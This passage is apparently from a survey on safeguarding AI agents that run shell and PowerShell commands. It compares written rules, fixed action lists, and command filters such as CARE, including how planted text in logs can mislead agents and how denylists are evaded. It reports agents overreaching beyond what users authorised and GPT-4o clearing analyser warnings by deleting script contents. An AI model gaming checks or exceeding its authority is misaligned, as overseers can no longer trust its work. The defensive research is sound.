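### The case for written rules

The best argument for written rules is that they can include context that no filter has. An administrator can explain that the finance team closes its accounts on the last day of the month, or that an old-looking folder holds the only copy of something. Yan's results support this. If between 84% and 96% of security rules have no matching control, many of them would no longer exist in any form if they were deleted from the file.

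Written rules also add almost no overhead per command, because they don't require a second model or a pause for approval. But they take up space in the text the model must read, and a long list may weaken each rule in it. More text can even backfire, as the policy text did with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the test by Barbieri and colleagues.

Supporters can also argue that written rules reduce the number of dangerous proposals, so fewer get past later safeguards. Suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous commands a week and a later check stops 90% of them, so one gets through each week. If written rules halve the dangerous proposals, one gets through every two weeks. This assumes that the check still stops 90% of them, which is uncertain, because an unusual situation that leads a model to break a rule may also lead it to propose a command that the check's author didn't foresee.

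The data partly support this last argument. Stating what the user had authorised removed most of the overreach in the 76 hand-picked tasks but much less of it in the broader set. Sharma's experiments measured obedience more directly. When a coding agent had only a written instruction file, 67.0% of its finished changes followed every rule that Sharma's program could check. Most of those rules concerned programming conventions. Agents may follow a ban on formatting drives more reliably than a preferred code style, but these experiments didn't test that.

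A failure rate close to a third would be far too high for a rule against erasing disks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, whatever someone has persuaded the model to do. This suggests that administrators should write every important rule in the instructions and separately enforce any rule whose violation would cause serious harm.

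### Turning prose into enforceable rules

Enforcing a rule usually means writing it a second time, as code. Several research systems automate this translation. ContextCov, Sharma's system, works in four steps:

1. A program splits the instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" therefore remains a rule about backend tests.
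2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, and sorts it by type.
3. A coding agent writes a short program that checks the rule, then tests and corrects it. Developers can read and edit the result.
4. When the working agent issues a command, the relevant checks run first. If the command breaks a rule, they block it and return the rule's text, so that the agent can try something else.

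The command checks run without a language model once they have been created. ContextCov uses a language model to check rules that require judgement, but that model can only issue warnings.

Sharma tested the system on 12 software projects, where it produced 788 checks, including 296 for commands. When the checks searched existing code, human reviewers confirmed 82.81% of a sample of 384 reported violations. On 300 programming tasks, 67.0% of finished changes followed every rule with the written file alone, compared with 88.3% with the checks added and 50.3% with a second language model criticising the work instead. The violations that remained with the checks all concerned the content of the code rather than forbidden commands.

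The comparison favours ContextCov because violations were defined by its own checks. The instruction files were also written by a language model, which drew on the projects' existing documents and was told to include only explicit rules. Files that people write in a hurry may be vaguer and harder to translate.

Yan mentions two other systems. Prose2Policy turns written access rules into Rego, the language VIGIL uses for its Open Policy Agent rules. AutoCedar combines generated policies with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a policy has certain properties. Such a proof can rule out contradictions and gaps, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely, and it can't show that the policy does what the author intended if those properties were stated wrongly.

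The main difficulty is that a rule written for people depends on shared understanding. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. It takes "Use pnpm", the name of a program for installing packages, as a ban on three rival programs throughout the project, even if the author had only one folder in mind. Sharma defends this choice because a developer can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. On a live system a false alarm can be more expensive, for example if it blocks an urgent repair. The same problem would arise with an administrator's rules:

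| Written rule | Possible enforceable version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Don't delete anything the user may need | Ask before every deletion | Harmless deletions now cause interruptions |
| Don't restart production servers in working hours | Deny restarts from 9 to 5 on servers listed as production | The rule misses unlisted servers and other time zones |
| Stop a backup only in an emergency | Ask before stopping the backup program | The approver must decide what counts as an emergency |

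Some systems turn the user's request, rather than a standing policy, into rules. In *MasDrift* (2026), a model receives the request and a description of each available tool, then writes one rule per tool. Each rule specifies what the agent may use the tool on and whether it may do so now, only after approval, or never. If a rule is missing or malformed, the system asks the user, but this can't catch a well-formed rule that permits too much. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) also derives permissions from the wording of a task and opens a permission dialog when the wording is too vague.

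Basing permissions on the request keeps them close to what the job requires. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the request may be ambiguous and that an attacker who can alter it may obtain broader permissions. The paper also recommends measuring how often such systems refuse legitimate actions and how much work they create for users, as well as how many attacks they stop.

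An administrator can test each translated rule, whichever text it came from, with two commands, one that it should block and one that it should allow. For the ban on disabling the virus scanner, the allowed command might check whether the scanner is running. A rule is too broad if it blocks both commands and no longer serves its purpose if it blocks neither.

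## Limiting the model to a fixed list of actions

The model picks an action from a fixed list, such as "stop process", and fills in the details, such as which process to stop. Ordinary code then builds the command from a template that a person wrote in advance, so the model never writes a command itself. If the tool has no way to format a drive, nobody has to translate a ban on formatting drives into code.

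Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. The model works as a translator that turns a request in ordinary words into one of several prepared commands. They compare it with other designs for an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer:

| Design | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
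| The model can use the whole shell | It can attempt any task | It may delete many files by mistake, and text in any file may mislead it |
| The user confirms each shell command | A person sees every command | Most users can't judge the commands |
| The model picks from a fixed list | Text planted in files can't mislead the model, which never reads them | Developers must prepare every command, and the assistant loses most of its skill at loosely worded searches |
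| The model commits to a plan before it reads any files | Planted text can't add a new kind of action | Planted text may still change what an action applies to |

The protection in the third row holds only if the model never reads untrusted text, including the results of its own actions. An assistant that only translates requests can meet this condition, but a tool that diagnoses faults or investigates attacks usually can't, because it has to read logs. For such a tool, a fixed list limits the damage that planted instructions can do, but the model may still follow them.

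### From an alert to a firewall command

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system of this kind for security monitoring. Small programs on an organisation's computers send logs to a central manager, which groups related alerts into incidents. A language model analyses each incident and recommends one or more of six actions:

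- block an IP address (the network address of a computer)
- kill a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user account
- run a custom script from a template held by the manager

Suppose someone at the address 198.51.100.7 is trying to guess passwords on a Windows server. The manager sends the model a record of the incident, with the server's identity, the alert level and an excerpt from the log. The model returns its analysis, the action "block IP" and the address. Before anything runs, the system makes three checks:

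1. **The action must be on the list.** "Block IP" is, but "turn off the firewall" would fail.
2. **The argument must have the right form.** For this action, it must be a valid IP address. A name would fail, as would an address with extra text attached.
3. **The finished command must pass a scan.** It may use only permitted programs, and it must not contain certain special characters or destructive patterns.

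Between the second and third checks, the manager inserts the address into a template for the server's operating system. A suitable PowerShell template might be:

`New-NetFirewallRule -DisplayName "Blocked address" -Direction Inbound -RemoteAddress {address} -Action Block`

The model supplies only the address in this command. On a Linux machine, the same recommendation would produce a different command, and the model wouldn't need to account for the difference.

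The program on the server then runs the command. The manager records the command, the model's reasons and the result. It also caps the number of actions in each round and waits before repeating an action on the same target, so a burst of alerts can't trigger unlimited changes.

If the templates are sound, the final scan should rarely find anything. It is there to catch mistakes in the templates, and it matters most for custom scripts.

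### The right action on the wrong target

If the model returns the address of the company's own payroll server, all three checks pass, because the action is on the list, the address is valid and the finished command looks normal. The server then loses a connection it needs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and argument, though not the wording of the command.

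They also describe the six actions as safe, but deleting the wrong file or disabling the wrong account can stop people from working. Quarantine is easier to undo than deletion and often serves the same purpose, so a cautious organisation could leave "delete file" off its list.

A live exercise showed how often the model's choices went wrong. The researchers staged three kinds of attack against a test system and required manual approval for every action. From 54 alerts, the model recommended 41 actions:

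| Simulated attack | Actions recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 36 | Right action and right target |
| Running a malicious program | 1 | Right action, wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 4 | Blocked an address instead of disabling the account |

The overall score was 36 out of 41, but all 36 correct answers came from the password attack, where the log clearly showed which address to block. None of the five recommendations in the other two scenarios was fully correct.

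Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their controls limited the damage from both kinds of mistake, but this overstates the evidence, because they sent no command to any machine. They report that the argument check would have rejected the one wrong target because it did not have the expected form. The four address blocks were well-formed actions from the list, so the checks would not have stopped them. Blocking an address also leaves a stolen account usable from other addresses.

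The manager could catch a well-formed but wrong target by keeping a list of addresses it must never block, or by rejecting any action that would stop a process that doesn't appear in the evidence for the incident.

### Screening the alerts

Koutidis and colleagues placed a separate filter between the manager and the model because logs can carry prompt injections. The filter uses NeMo Guardrails, a ready-made toolkit for screening a language model's inputs and outputs.

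The filter uses a model to check whether a log contains instructions aimed at the system. A log that only describes an attack should pass. If the log passes, the main model analyses the incident, and a further call checks the answer for personal data and details of the company's network. If the filter finds planted instructions, the main model never receives the log.

To test the filter, the researchers placed 150 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests in realistic log entries. They added 50 disguised versions, for a total of 200, and used 1,000 ordinary log lines as the harmless set. The detection rate reported here is the paper's "recall".

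| | Model alone | Model with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 25.0% (50 of 200) | 94.5% (189 of 200) |
| False-positive rate | 0% (0 of 1,000) | 0.1% (1 of 1,000) |
| Median time | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |
| Time within which 95% finished | 0.48 seconds | 27.41 seconds |

The gain in detection is large, and the researchers didn't tune the filter to the test. But the public collections were made to test whether a model will produce harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. Someone attacking this system would more likely want it to block the wrong server or ignore an intrusion, and the filter may do better or worse against such text. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since one error in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of almost 0.6%.

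The delay arises because a harmless log needs three model calls in a row, which usually took 10 to 15 seconds on the single Apple computer used for the test. When a small model decided which logs needed the full filter, the median delay fell to 0.18 seconds, but the detection rate also dropped, to 58.0%.

Because of the 14-second delay, Koutidis and colleagues advise using the system with human review or where a delayed response is acceptable. Another 14 seconds hardly matters for the many incidents that analysts already take minutes to respond to, but it would be too long if the system had to approve every login. The results of their live exercise are a stronger reason for human review than the delay, because a faster system would still have picked the wrong response in the two harder scenarios.

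### A support tool that must diagnose first

Endpoint Care, a commercial support agent from the software company idemeum, uses a fixed list of actions to handle faults on employees' computers. Each type of problem has a "skill", which idemeum's *Architecture* defines as a playbook in ordinary language with its own list of permitted tools. A tool is a piece of reviewed code that performs one action, such as scanning a disk. The model can choose tools and supply their arguments, but it can't write commands.

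According to idemeum's *What are guardrails?*, every request has to pass four gates:

| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Intent screening | The request concerns IT support and doesn't try to manipulate the agent |
| Plan validation | Every step uses a tool on the skill's list, and diagnosis comes before repair |
| Policy evaluation | The organisation permits the actions, or an administrator approves them |
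| Execution | Each step stays within the user's own account, and risky steps need a preview and the user's consent |

For the slow laptop, plan validation would reject a plan that deleted temporary files before measuring disk use. None of the plan would run, and the agent would have to revise it. When a step is missing, SOCpilot, the incident-response checker described earlier, adds it instead of rejecting the plan. Sending the plan back takes longer but lets the model reconsider the later steps.

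The rule about order guarantees only that a diagnosis takes place. The model may still misread the result and stop the wrong process.

Since the model commits to its plan before anything runs, text in a log shouldn't be able to add another tool halfway through. It could still affect the arguments, which is the weakness Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify in fixed plans. The tools partly address this because, as idemeum's *Tools overview* explains, each one refuses protected targets, such as processes that Windows needs, whatever the plan contains. The tool for stopping a process also has a label that forces a preview and a consent request, so neither the model nor a skill's author can leave them out.

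The same document argues that developers can review and test a fixed tool once, whereas a generated script is new code every time. This is a strong argument for common repairs, which may run thousands of times. But a mistake that reviewers miss will recur on every machine where the tool runs. These descriptions also come from the product's vendor and include no test results for any of the four gates.

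### Restricted actions in industrial systems

Engineers limited what automated systems could do long before language models existed. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. It recommends allowing only the functions that the equipment needs. Allowlists of programs are practical in these systems because the set of programs rarely changes.

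The guide also describes preprogrammed responses to failures. For example, the equipment may alert the operator and then do nothing, shut the process down safely or keep its last setting. The safest response depends on the process, so people who understand the equipment choose it.

A list of actions designed for office computers could be dangerous in a factory. The guide suggests that virus protection on industrial equipment should notify someone instead of quarantining a file, but quarantine is one of the six actions in the system Koutidis and colleagues built. The guide also warns that shutting a system down may not always be feasible.

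Koutidis and colleagues say their design is well suited to industrial systems, and they cite the guide as limiting automated containment to actions that operators have vetted. The guide's entry on automated incident handling gives no advice specific to industrial equipment, so it supports the design through its more general recommendations. The researchers have not yet tested their system on industrial equipment.

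### Faults that are not on the list

The main drawback of a fixed list is that the model can't repair a fault nobody anticipated. In the VIGIL pilot, for example, one laptop froze after sleeping. A model limited to a fixed list could have repaired it only if its developers had already prepared all the necessary changes.

idemeum's *Built-in skills* says that the supplied playbooks cover the most common problems, which make up most of a typical helpdesk's work. If no skill matches a request, the agent collects diagnostic information and passes the case to the IT staff. This is a sensible way to fail, since a technician receives a case with the evidence attached. But the cases left for people will be the unusual ones, so the share of requests that such a tool resolves may overstate the amount of work it saves.

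A fixed list can also favour one kind of response. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list is biased toward containment, and that repairs such as installing an update or restoring earlier settings would need a longer list or a person's approval. The list has no action to unblock an address or re-enable an account, so a person has to reverse the system's mistakes.

Developers will therefore be tempted to add a general-purpose entry, such as "run custom script". Whether this reopens the list depends on how much of the script the model can write:

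| What the model supplies | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| The name of a script that an administrator has reviewed | The list stays closed, with one more action |
| Arguments for a reviewed script | The list stays closed if the code checks each argument strictly |
| Part of the script's text | The list is open, because the model is writing commands again |

In the system by Koutidis and colleagues, the custom script comes from a template that the manager controls, which should keep it out of the last row. But the paper doesn't specify what input those templates may accept. A template with a free-text field would leave most of the checking to the final scan, and checking the text of a command is much harder than checking an IP address.

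Adding a playbook is a safer way to extend a list than adding a script. idemeum's *Custom skills* explains that administrators can upload their own skills or build them in a visual editor. The company says skills refer to existing tools and do not contain commands, so a new skill can combine permitted actions in a new way without adding another action. The editor for uploaded skills performs only basic syntax checks, which are unlikely to flag a printer-repair skill that has been given permission to delete files.

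### A fixed list for the slow laptop

For the laptop, a list of four actions is enough to cover the reasonable parts of the repair:

| Step | Action on the list | What the model supplies | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what takes up disk space | Measure disk use | A drive letter | The drive exists |
| 2. List the running processes | List processes | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Delete old temporary files | Delete temporary files | A minimum age | The age is at least 30 days; the folders are fixed in the code |
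| 4. Stop one process | Stop process | The process's number and name | Both match a running process that isn't protected |
| 5. Turn off real-time virus protection | None | – | – |
| 6. Format a second drive | None | – | – |

Steps 5 and 6 are no longer possible as the model first proposed them. Steps 3 and 4 still need the user's consent.

Limiting the arguments each action accepts matters as much as limiting the actions themselves. If the deletion tool accepted any folder, the model could empty the second drive without formatting it. A tool that could stop any process might stop the virus scanner, so the scanner and any running backup belong on the list of protected processes. The tool should compare the process number and name, as in step 4, immediately before it acts, because Windows can give a closed process's number to a new one.

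Some decisions require reading the files themselves, for example if the user also wants to clear out old downloads. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a separate model call for each file, with the answer restricted to a fixed choice such as yes or no. The model that plans the repair never reads the contents, and instructions hidden in one file can affect only what happens to that file.

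If the laptop is slow because its disk is failing, none of the four actions will help. The tool should stop and send the disk and process readings to a technician rather than pick the closest action on its list.

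## Checking the text of a command before it runs

An agent that writes its own commands can attempt repairs that no fixed list covers, so its guard has to handle commands that nobody prepared in advance. The quickest way to check these commands is to have a program examine the text of each one before the shell receives it.

### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist blocks the commands on it and permits all others, while an allowlist permits only the commands on it. The choice matters most for commands that the list's author never thought of, because only an allowlist blocks them.

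Agents that work in a terminal usually combine the two. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the common arrangement. The program checks the denylist first, and a match there is final even if the allowlist contains the same command. It checks the allowlist next. Any command on neither list goes to a person or a second model for a decision. Three PowerShell commands show the difference:

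| Command | Listed? | Denylist alone | Allowlist alone | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Get-Process` | On the allowlist | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `Format-Volume` | On the denylist | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| `Clear-RecycleBin` | On neither | Allow | Deny | Ask |

"Ask" is the right verdict for the last command because emptying the recycle bin may be a sensible way to free space on a full disk, but it may also destroy the only copy of a file that someone deleted by mistake.

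Requiring approval for every command that isn't on an allowlist interrupts users more often. Some agents let users add a command to the allowlist when asked to approve it, so that they aren't asked again, but the new entry can be too broad. A user who approves the deletion of one temporary file by adding `Remove-Item` to the allowlist, without naming a folder, also approves every later deletion that uses the command.

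Both kinds of list compare a command's wording with patterns, but many different wordings can often produce the same result. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public software projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% let through something they were meant to block. They assumed an attacker who knows the list. Denylists protect better against accidents than against attacks, because a model that has misjudged a repair will probably propose the ordinary command for the job, which is also the one most likely to be on the list.

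### How CARE scores a command

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that combines several kinds of evidence into a score, whereas a list offers only a match or no match. The filter checks Bash commands on Linux, one at a time. It receives the command and a few facts that help it interpret file paths, such as the location of the user's home folder, but not the user's request or the conversation.

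The filter first normalises the command, which means rewriting it in a standard form. For example, if the command starts a second shell only to run something inside it, the filter removes that outer layer. It keeps the original text alongside the new version and runs nothing.

Next, a parser turns the command into a tree that separates the programs, their arguments and the symbols that connect them. In `ps aux | grep backup`, the tree contains two commands joined by a pipe, which passes the output of the first to the second. The tree also marks "backup" as a word to search for rather than a program to run. VIGIL's word-matching rules cannot make this distinction. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk terms, the filter denies the command.

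The filter then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

| Symbol | What it measures | Examples from the paper's appendix |
|---|---|---|
| *s*<sub>sem</sub> | The operation | Reading a file, 0; copying one, 0.15; a download, 0.40; destroying data, up to 1.00 |
| *s*<sub>path</sub> | The files or folders involved | Reading system settings, 0.10; changing them, 0.70; any access to stored cloud passwords, 0.85 |
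| *s*<sub>pat</sub> | Resemblance to known dangerous commands | The rule author's confidence, multiplied by a weight for the rule's source |
| *δ*<sub>struct</sub> | The structure of the command | An ordinary pipe, 0.05; running a piece of text as code, 0.90 |

Certain options raise the operation score, up to the maximum of 1. If a command involves several paths, only the highest path score counts.

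The pattern score draws on 139 rules. Ninety-two come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and have a source weight of 1.00. Another 31 come from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that attackers misuse, and have a weight of 0.85. The researchers wrote the other 16 and gave them a weight of 0.60. A matching rule's score is its confidence multiplied by its source weight, so a rule with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.90 if it comes from MITRE and 0.54 if the researchers wrote it. If several rules match, the highest score counts.

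The final score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × *s*<sub>sem</sub> + 0.3 × *s*<sub>path</sub> + 0.3 × *s*<sub>pat</sub> + 0.1 × *δ*<sub>struct</sub>

The four weights add up to 1, so the result also lies between 0 and 1. It is a rough ranking of risk, not a probability. The filter allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between is unclear and needs a further step.

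### Three commands worked through

The first command below displays the version of Linux, the second deletes the system's logs, and the third uses the copying program `rsync` to send a finished piece of software to another server.

| | `cat /etc/os-release` | `rm -rf /var/log/*` | `rsync` to a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Path | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Pattern | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
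| Structure | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | **0.03** | **0.795** | **0.345** |
| **Result** | Allow | Deny | Unclear |

For the deletion, the sum is 0.285 + 0.21 + 0.30 = 0.795. The paper is inconsistent about the path score, which is 1.00 in a worked example and 0.70 in the appendix. The sum here uses 0.70. Using 1.00 would raise the total to 0.885 without changing the verdict.

The first command reads from `/etc`, the folder that holds most of a Linux machine's settings. A crude filter that blocked every mention of that folder would block this command. CARE's path score distinguishes reading from writing, so harmlessly reading a system file barely affects the command's score.

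### What happens to unclear commands

An unclear command doesn't always go to a language model. The filter denies it at once if any of these conditions holds:

- It matches a rule from a public catalogue whose weighted confidence is at least 0.80.
- It changes a protected system file, or touches a file that holds secrets.
- Its operation belongs to a high-risk class and scores at least 0.70.

If none of the conditions holds, a language model receives the command, its score and the evidence behind the score. It is instructed to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. The `rsync` command met none of the conditions, so it went to the model, which allowed it.

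In the main test, described below, 117 of 549 commands were unclear. The conditions settled 94 of them, and the model decided the other 23. It confirmed 20 denials and allowed three, all harmless `rsync` transfers.

These rules suit a programmer's agent better than an administrator's. CARE gives `systemctl`, which starts, stops and restarts services on many Linux machines, an operation score of 0.80. It puts `systemctl` in the class for commands that keep a program running permanently, because attackers use it for that purpose. The command `systemctl restart nginx`, which restarts a common web server, would therefore score 0.24 from its operation alone. That score is in the unclear range, but the third condition would apparently deny the command before it reached the model. Administrators restart services routinely, so anyone adopting this design for system administration would have to rescore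 such commands first.

### How CARE compares with other checks

Liu and colleagues tested CARE and 11 alternatives, including no guard, on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. Most of the dangerous commands came from public security-testing collections, and most of the harmless ones came from a collection that pairs plain-language requests with Bash commands. They had set CARE's weights and thresholds on a separate group of 1,313 commands, and they kept close variants of the same command out of the test.

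| Check | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language-model judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

The 22 patterns blocked no harmless commands but missed more than four in five dangerous ones. Granite Guardian missed the fewest dangerous commands but blocked nearly half of the harmless ones. CARE missed slightly more dangerous commands than Granite Guardian but blocked far fewer harmless ones.

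Other ready-made safety models detected fewer of the dangerous commands. Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 39.55%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard detected 30.00% and took 460 ms per command. Their developers built them mainly to judge whether text is harmful, and a command that wipes a disk contains no offensive words.

The judge in the comparison was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mid-sized model that newer ones have overtaken, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would judge commands. The times were measured on a server with four H100 graphics processors. A laptop would run the language models much more slowly, but the version of CARE without a language model doesn't need a graphics processor.

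Adding the language model to CARE removed the false alarms on the three `rsync` transfers and changed nothing else. The difference is too small to rule out chance.

### Which parts of the filter matter

Liu and colleagues also removed one part at a time from the version without a language model:

| Part removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Operation score | 42.27% | 1.82% |
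| Path score | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Pattern score | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Parsing and structure score | 73.18% | 1.82% |

Identifying a command's operation and target contributed more than checking it against a catalogue of known attack patterns. This helps administrators, because accidents always involve an operation and a target but rarely resemble a known attack. Those patterns also caused most of the false alarms.

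CARE behaves like a denylist for programs it does not recognise. It recognises about 250 programs and gives any other an operation score of 0.35, which has a weight of 0.3. If nothing else about the command raises suspicion, its total is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is below 0.15, so the filter allows it.

The researchers' own figures suggest that a stricter default would stop more dangerous commands but also block more harmless ones. When they lowered the first threshold to 0.10 and treated unclear commands as blocked, the filter stopped 46 more dangerous commands and 70 more harmless ones, which raised the detection rate to 96.82% and the false-positive rate to 23.10%. Most of these additional commands probably used unlisted programs. Raising the weight of the operation score to 0.6, which also lifts unlisted programs over the original threshold, produced the same two rates.

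A filter that can only allow or deny commands must risk one of these two errors. If an administrator is available, the tool can instead prompt them about unlisted programs, and they can add the harmless ones to the list as they come up.

### Unfamiliar and model-written commands

CARE did less well on dangerous commands from sources that played little or no part in its design. Liu and colleagues don't report detection rates for these sets, but their other figures imply the following counts:

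| Source of the dangerous commands | 22 text patterns | Language-model judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins entries for programs its rules did not cover | 24 of 69 | 61 of 69 | 41 of 69 |
| Exploit-DB, an archive of published attack code | 86 of 123 | 88 of 123 | 66 of 123 |

On the second set, the 22 simple patterns beat CARE because published attack code often contains the same few destructive phrases. The language-model judge had the highest detection rate on both sets, but it also blocked 22% to 23% of the harmless commands. CARE blocked 8% to 13% of them, many times its rate in the main test. About three in ten of the harmless commands looked dangerous, such as a search that deletes old temporary files.

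Liu and colleagues also measured how many harmful commands would have taken effect. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B harmful requests, collected the 600 commands it wrote, and ran them in a sandbox. The realised harm rate is the share of commands that passed the guard and ran successfully. Without a guard it was 74.83%, because about a quarter of the commands failed to run. CARE without its language model cut the rate to 37.33%, about half the unguarded rate.

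With the language model switched on, the rate was 52.50%. The model allowed many commands that the scores had marked as unclear, so 91 more of the 600 ran. The same model had written the commands, and the researchers suspect it missed the same problems when judging them as when writing them. A judge from a different developer might avoid this, but they didn't test one in CARE.

Granite Guardian had the lowest realised harm rate, 26.33%, but it denied 71.83% of the commands, and elsewhere it denied harmless commands almost as often. This rate counts only whether a command ran, so filling a temporary folder and erasing a database would count the same.

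Avoiding three false alarms does not justify letting 91 harmful commands through if the agent reads text from outsiders or works on an important server. For an agent that only handles its own user's requests, the language model may prevent enough interruptions to be worth using.

### What the rates mean in daily use

In the main test, 40% of the commands were dangerous. The share in ordinary work is much lower, so more of the alarms are false. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous ones (75.91% of 100), miss 24, and block about 90 harmless ones (0.91% of 9,900). The same arithmetic for the other checks gives these results:

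| Check | Dangerous, stopped | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17 | 83 | 0 | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 67 | 33 | 1,114 | 6% |
| Granite Guardian | 82 | 18 | 4,544 | 2% |
| CARE | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |

Even with a false-positive rate below 1%, more than half of CARE's blocks would be mistakes. The estimate of 90 wrongly blocked commands is uncertain because it comes from three errors among 329 harmless commands. The true rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would mean about 260 wrongly blocked commands. At the rates from the harder comparisons, the number would be between 800 and 1,300.

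When a guard wrongly denies a command, the agent can usually find another way to do the task, but repeated wrong denials use up its turns. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 everyday shell tasks, such as counting entries in a web server's log, with up to five turns for each. The agent solved 65.33% of the tasks both without a guard and with CARE, which denied four commands in total. With Granite Guardian, which denied 529, it solved only 49.33%.

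The harm from the 24 missed commands is harder to assess. The filter is good enough if most of them only fill a folder with unwanted files, but catching the other 76 matters little if one of them formats a drive. An average detection rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an administrator should test the few worst commands separately, in several wordings.

### What the text doesn't show

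A command often runs instructions stored elsewhere. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to remove files left over from building a program. Its instructions are in a separate file called a Makefile, and they may delete only the leftover files in one project but the source code and its history in another. No filter that checks only the command's text can distinguish these cases.

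When Wu and colleagues tested CARE with harm hidden in this way, 69.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any check. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has the same limit, since it also judges a command without seeing what it does.

Much of an administrator's work consists of running saved scripts. A command such as `.\cleanup.ps1` contains only a file name, so its text doesn't show what the script does. A filter could open the file and check each line, and for a short script it should. But the script may call a second one, download a third or start a compiled program that the filter can't read.

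Variables, which are named placeholders for values, can change what a command does without changing its text. The PowerShell command `Remove-Item "$folder\*"` deletes the contents of the folder stored in `$folder`. If an earlier step failed and left the variable empty, the path becomes `\*`, the top level of the current drive. To catch this, a text filter needs either the variable's value or a rule that sends every deletion with a path that contains an unknown value to a person.

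The text of a command also doesn't show what the user asked for, so a filter that receives only the command can't detect when an agent goes beyond the request. CARE gives a path score of 0 to anything in the agent's working folder or a temporary folder, because agents normally work there. If the user asks for one old report to be deleted and the agent tries to delete a different one in the same folder, the location adds nothing to the score.

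CARE also checks each command separately. Downloading a file, making it executable and running it are ordinary steps that may be dangerous together. Liu and colleagues exclude such sequences from the filter's scope and recommend combining it with a sandbox and reviewing the logs afterward.

### What exists for PowerShell

CARE's rules and parser don't cover PowerShell. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on PowerShell security has been almost entirely about recognising malware, with little work on the quality of legitimate administrative scripts.

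PSScriptAnalyzer is the standard tool for checking PowerShell scripts. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer* describes it as a static code checker and warns that support for it is limited. Its rules come from Microsoft's PowerShell team and other PowerShell users. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer Rules* lists each rule's severity, and some rules are off by default.

A few of the rules bear directly on safety. Microsoft's *AvoidUsingInvokeExpression* warns against a command that runs text as code, since the text may contain input from an untrusted source. CARE's structure score penalises the same practice in Bash. Another rule, listed in Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer rules and recommendations*, requires functions that change a system's state to support confirmation requests. It checks only that a function can request confirmation, and whether it does so depends on how the script uses the function.

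Most warnings are about other things. Zhang and colleagues analysed 400 public scripts, each with at least one warning or error, and grouped the results:

| Subject of the rule | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Style and readability | 66.4% |
| Errors in logic | 13.3% |
| Variables with too wide a reach | 8.1% |
| Confirmation of changes | 3.9% |
| Outdated or misused commands | 3.4% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 3.2% |

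The most frequent violation was the use of `Write-Host`, a command that displays text on the screen. The study's figure of over 60% for insecure model-written scripts includes any script that triggered a warning or error, so a script that only displayed a message with `Write-Host` could be counted alongside one that exposed a password.

A clean report doesn't prove that a script is safe. The analyser doesn't check whether the script has the right target, whether the user authorised the change or whether anyone can undo it. A line that formats the wrong drive can follow every style rule. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) uses the analyser to grade the code quality of malicious scripts, so it treats a clean report only as a sign of well-written code.

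An empty script also passes these checks. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o repair faulty scripts and checked 50 of the results by hand. Forty-eight still did their job, but in the other two the model had removed every warning by deleting the script's contents. An agent rewarded for a clean report could learn to do the same, so a tool that repairs scripts automatically should also compare the new version with the old one.

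The analyser is more useful as an aid to the model that writes the script. GPT-4o removed all the warnings and errors from 29.5% of faulty scripts when given only the script, and from 80.0% when also given the analyser's report. Zhang and colleagues then trained much smaller models on examples of faulty scripts, reports and repairs. In a separate test, one with 8 billion parameters repaired 87.8% of scripts without the analyser's report, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4o with the report.

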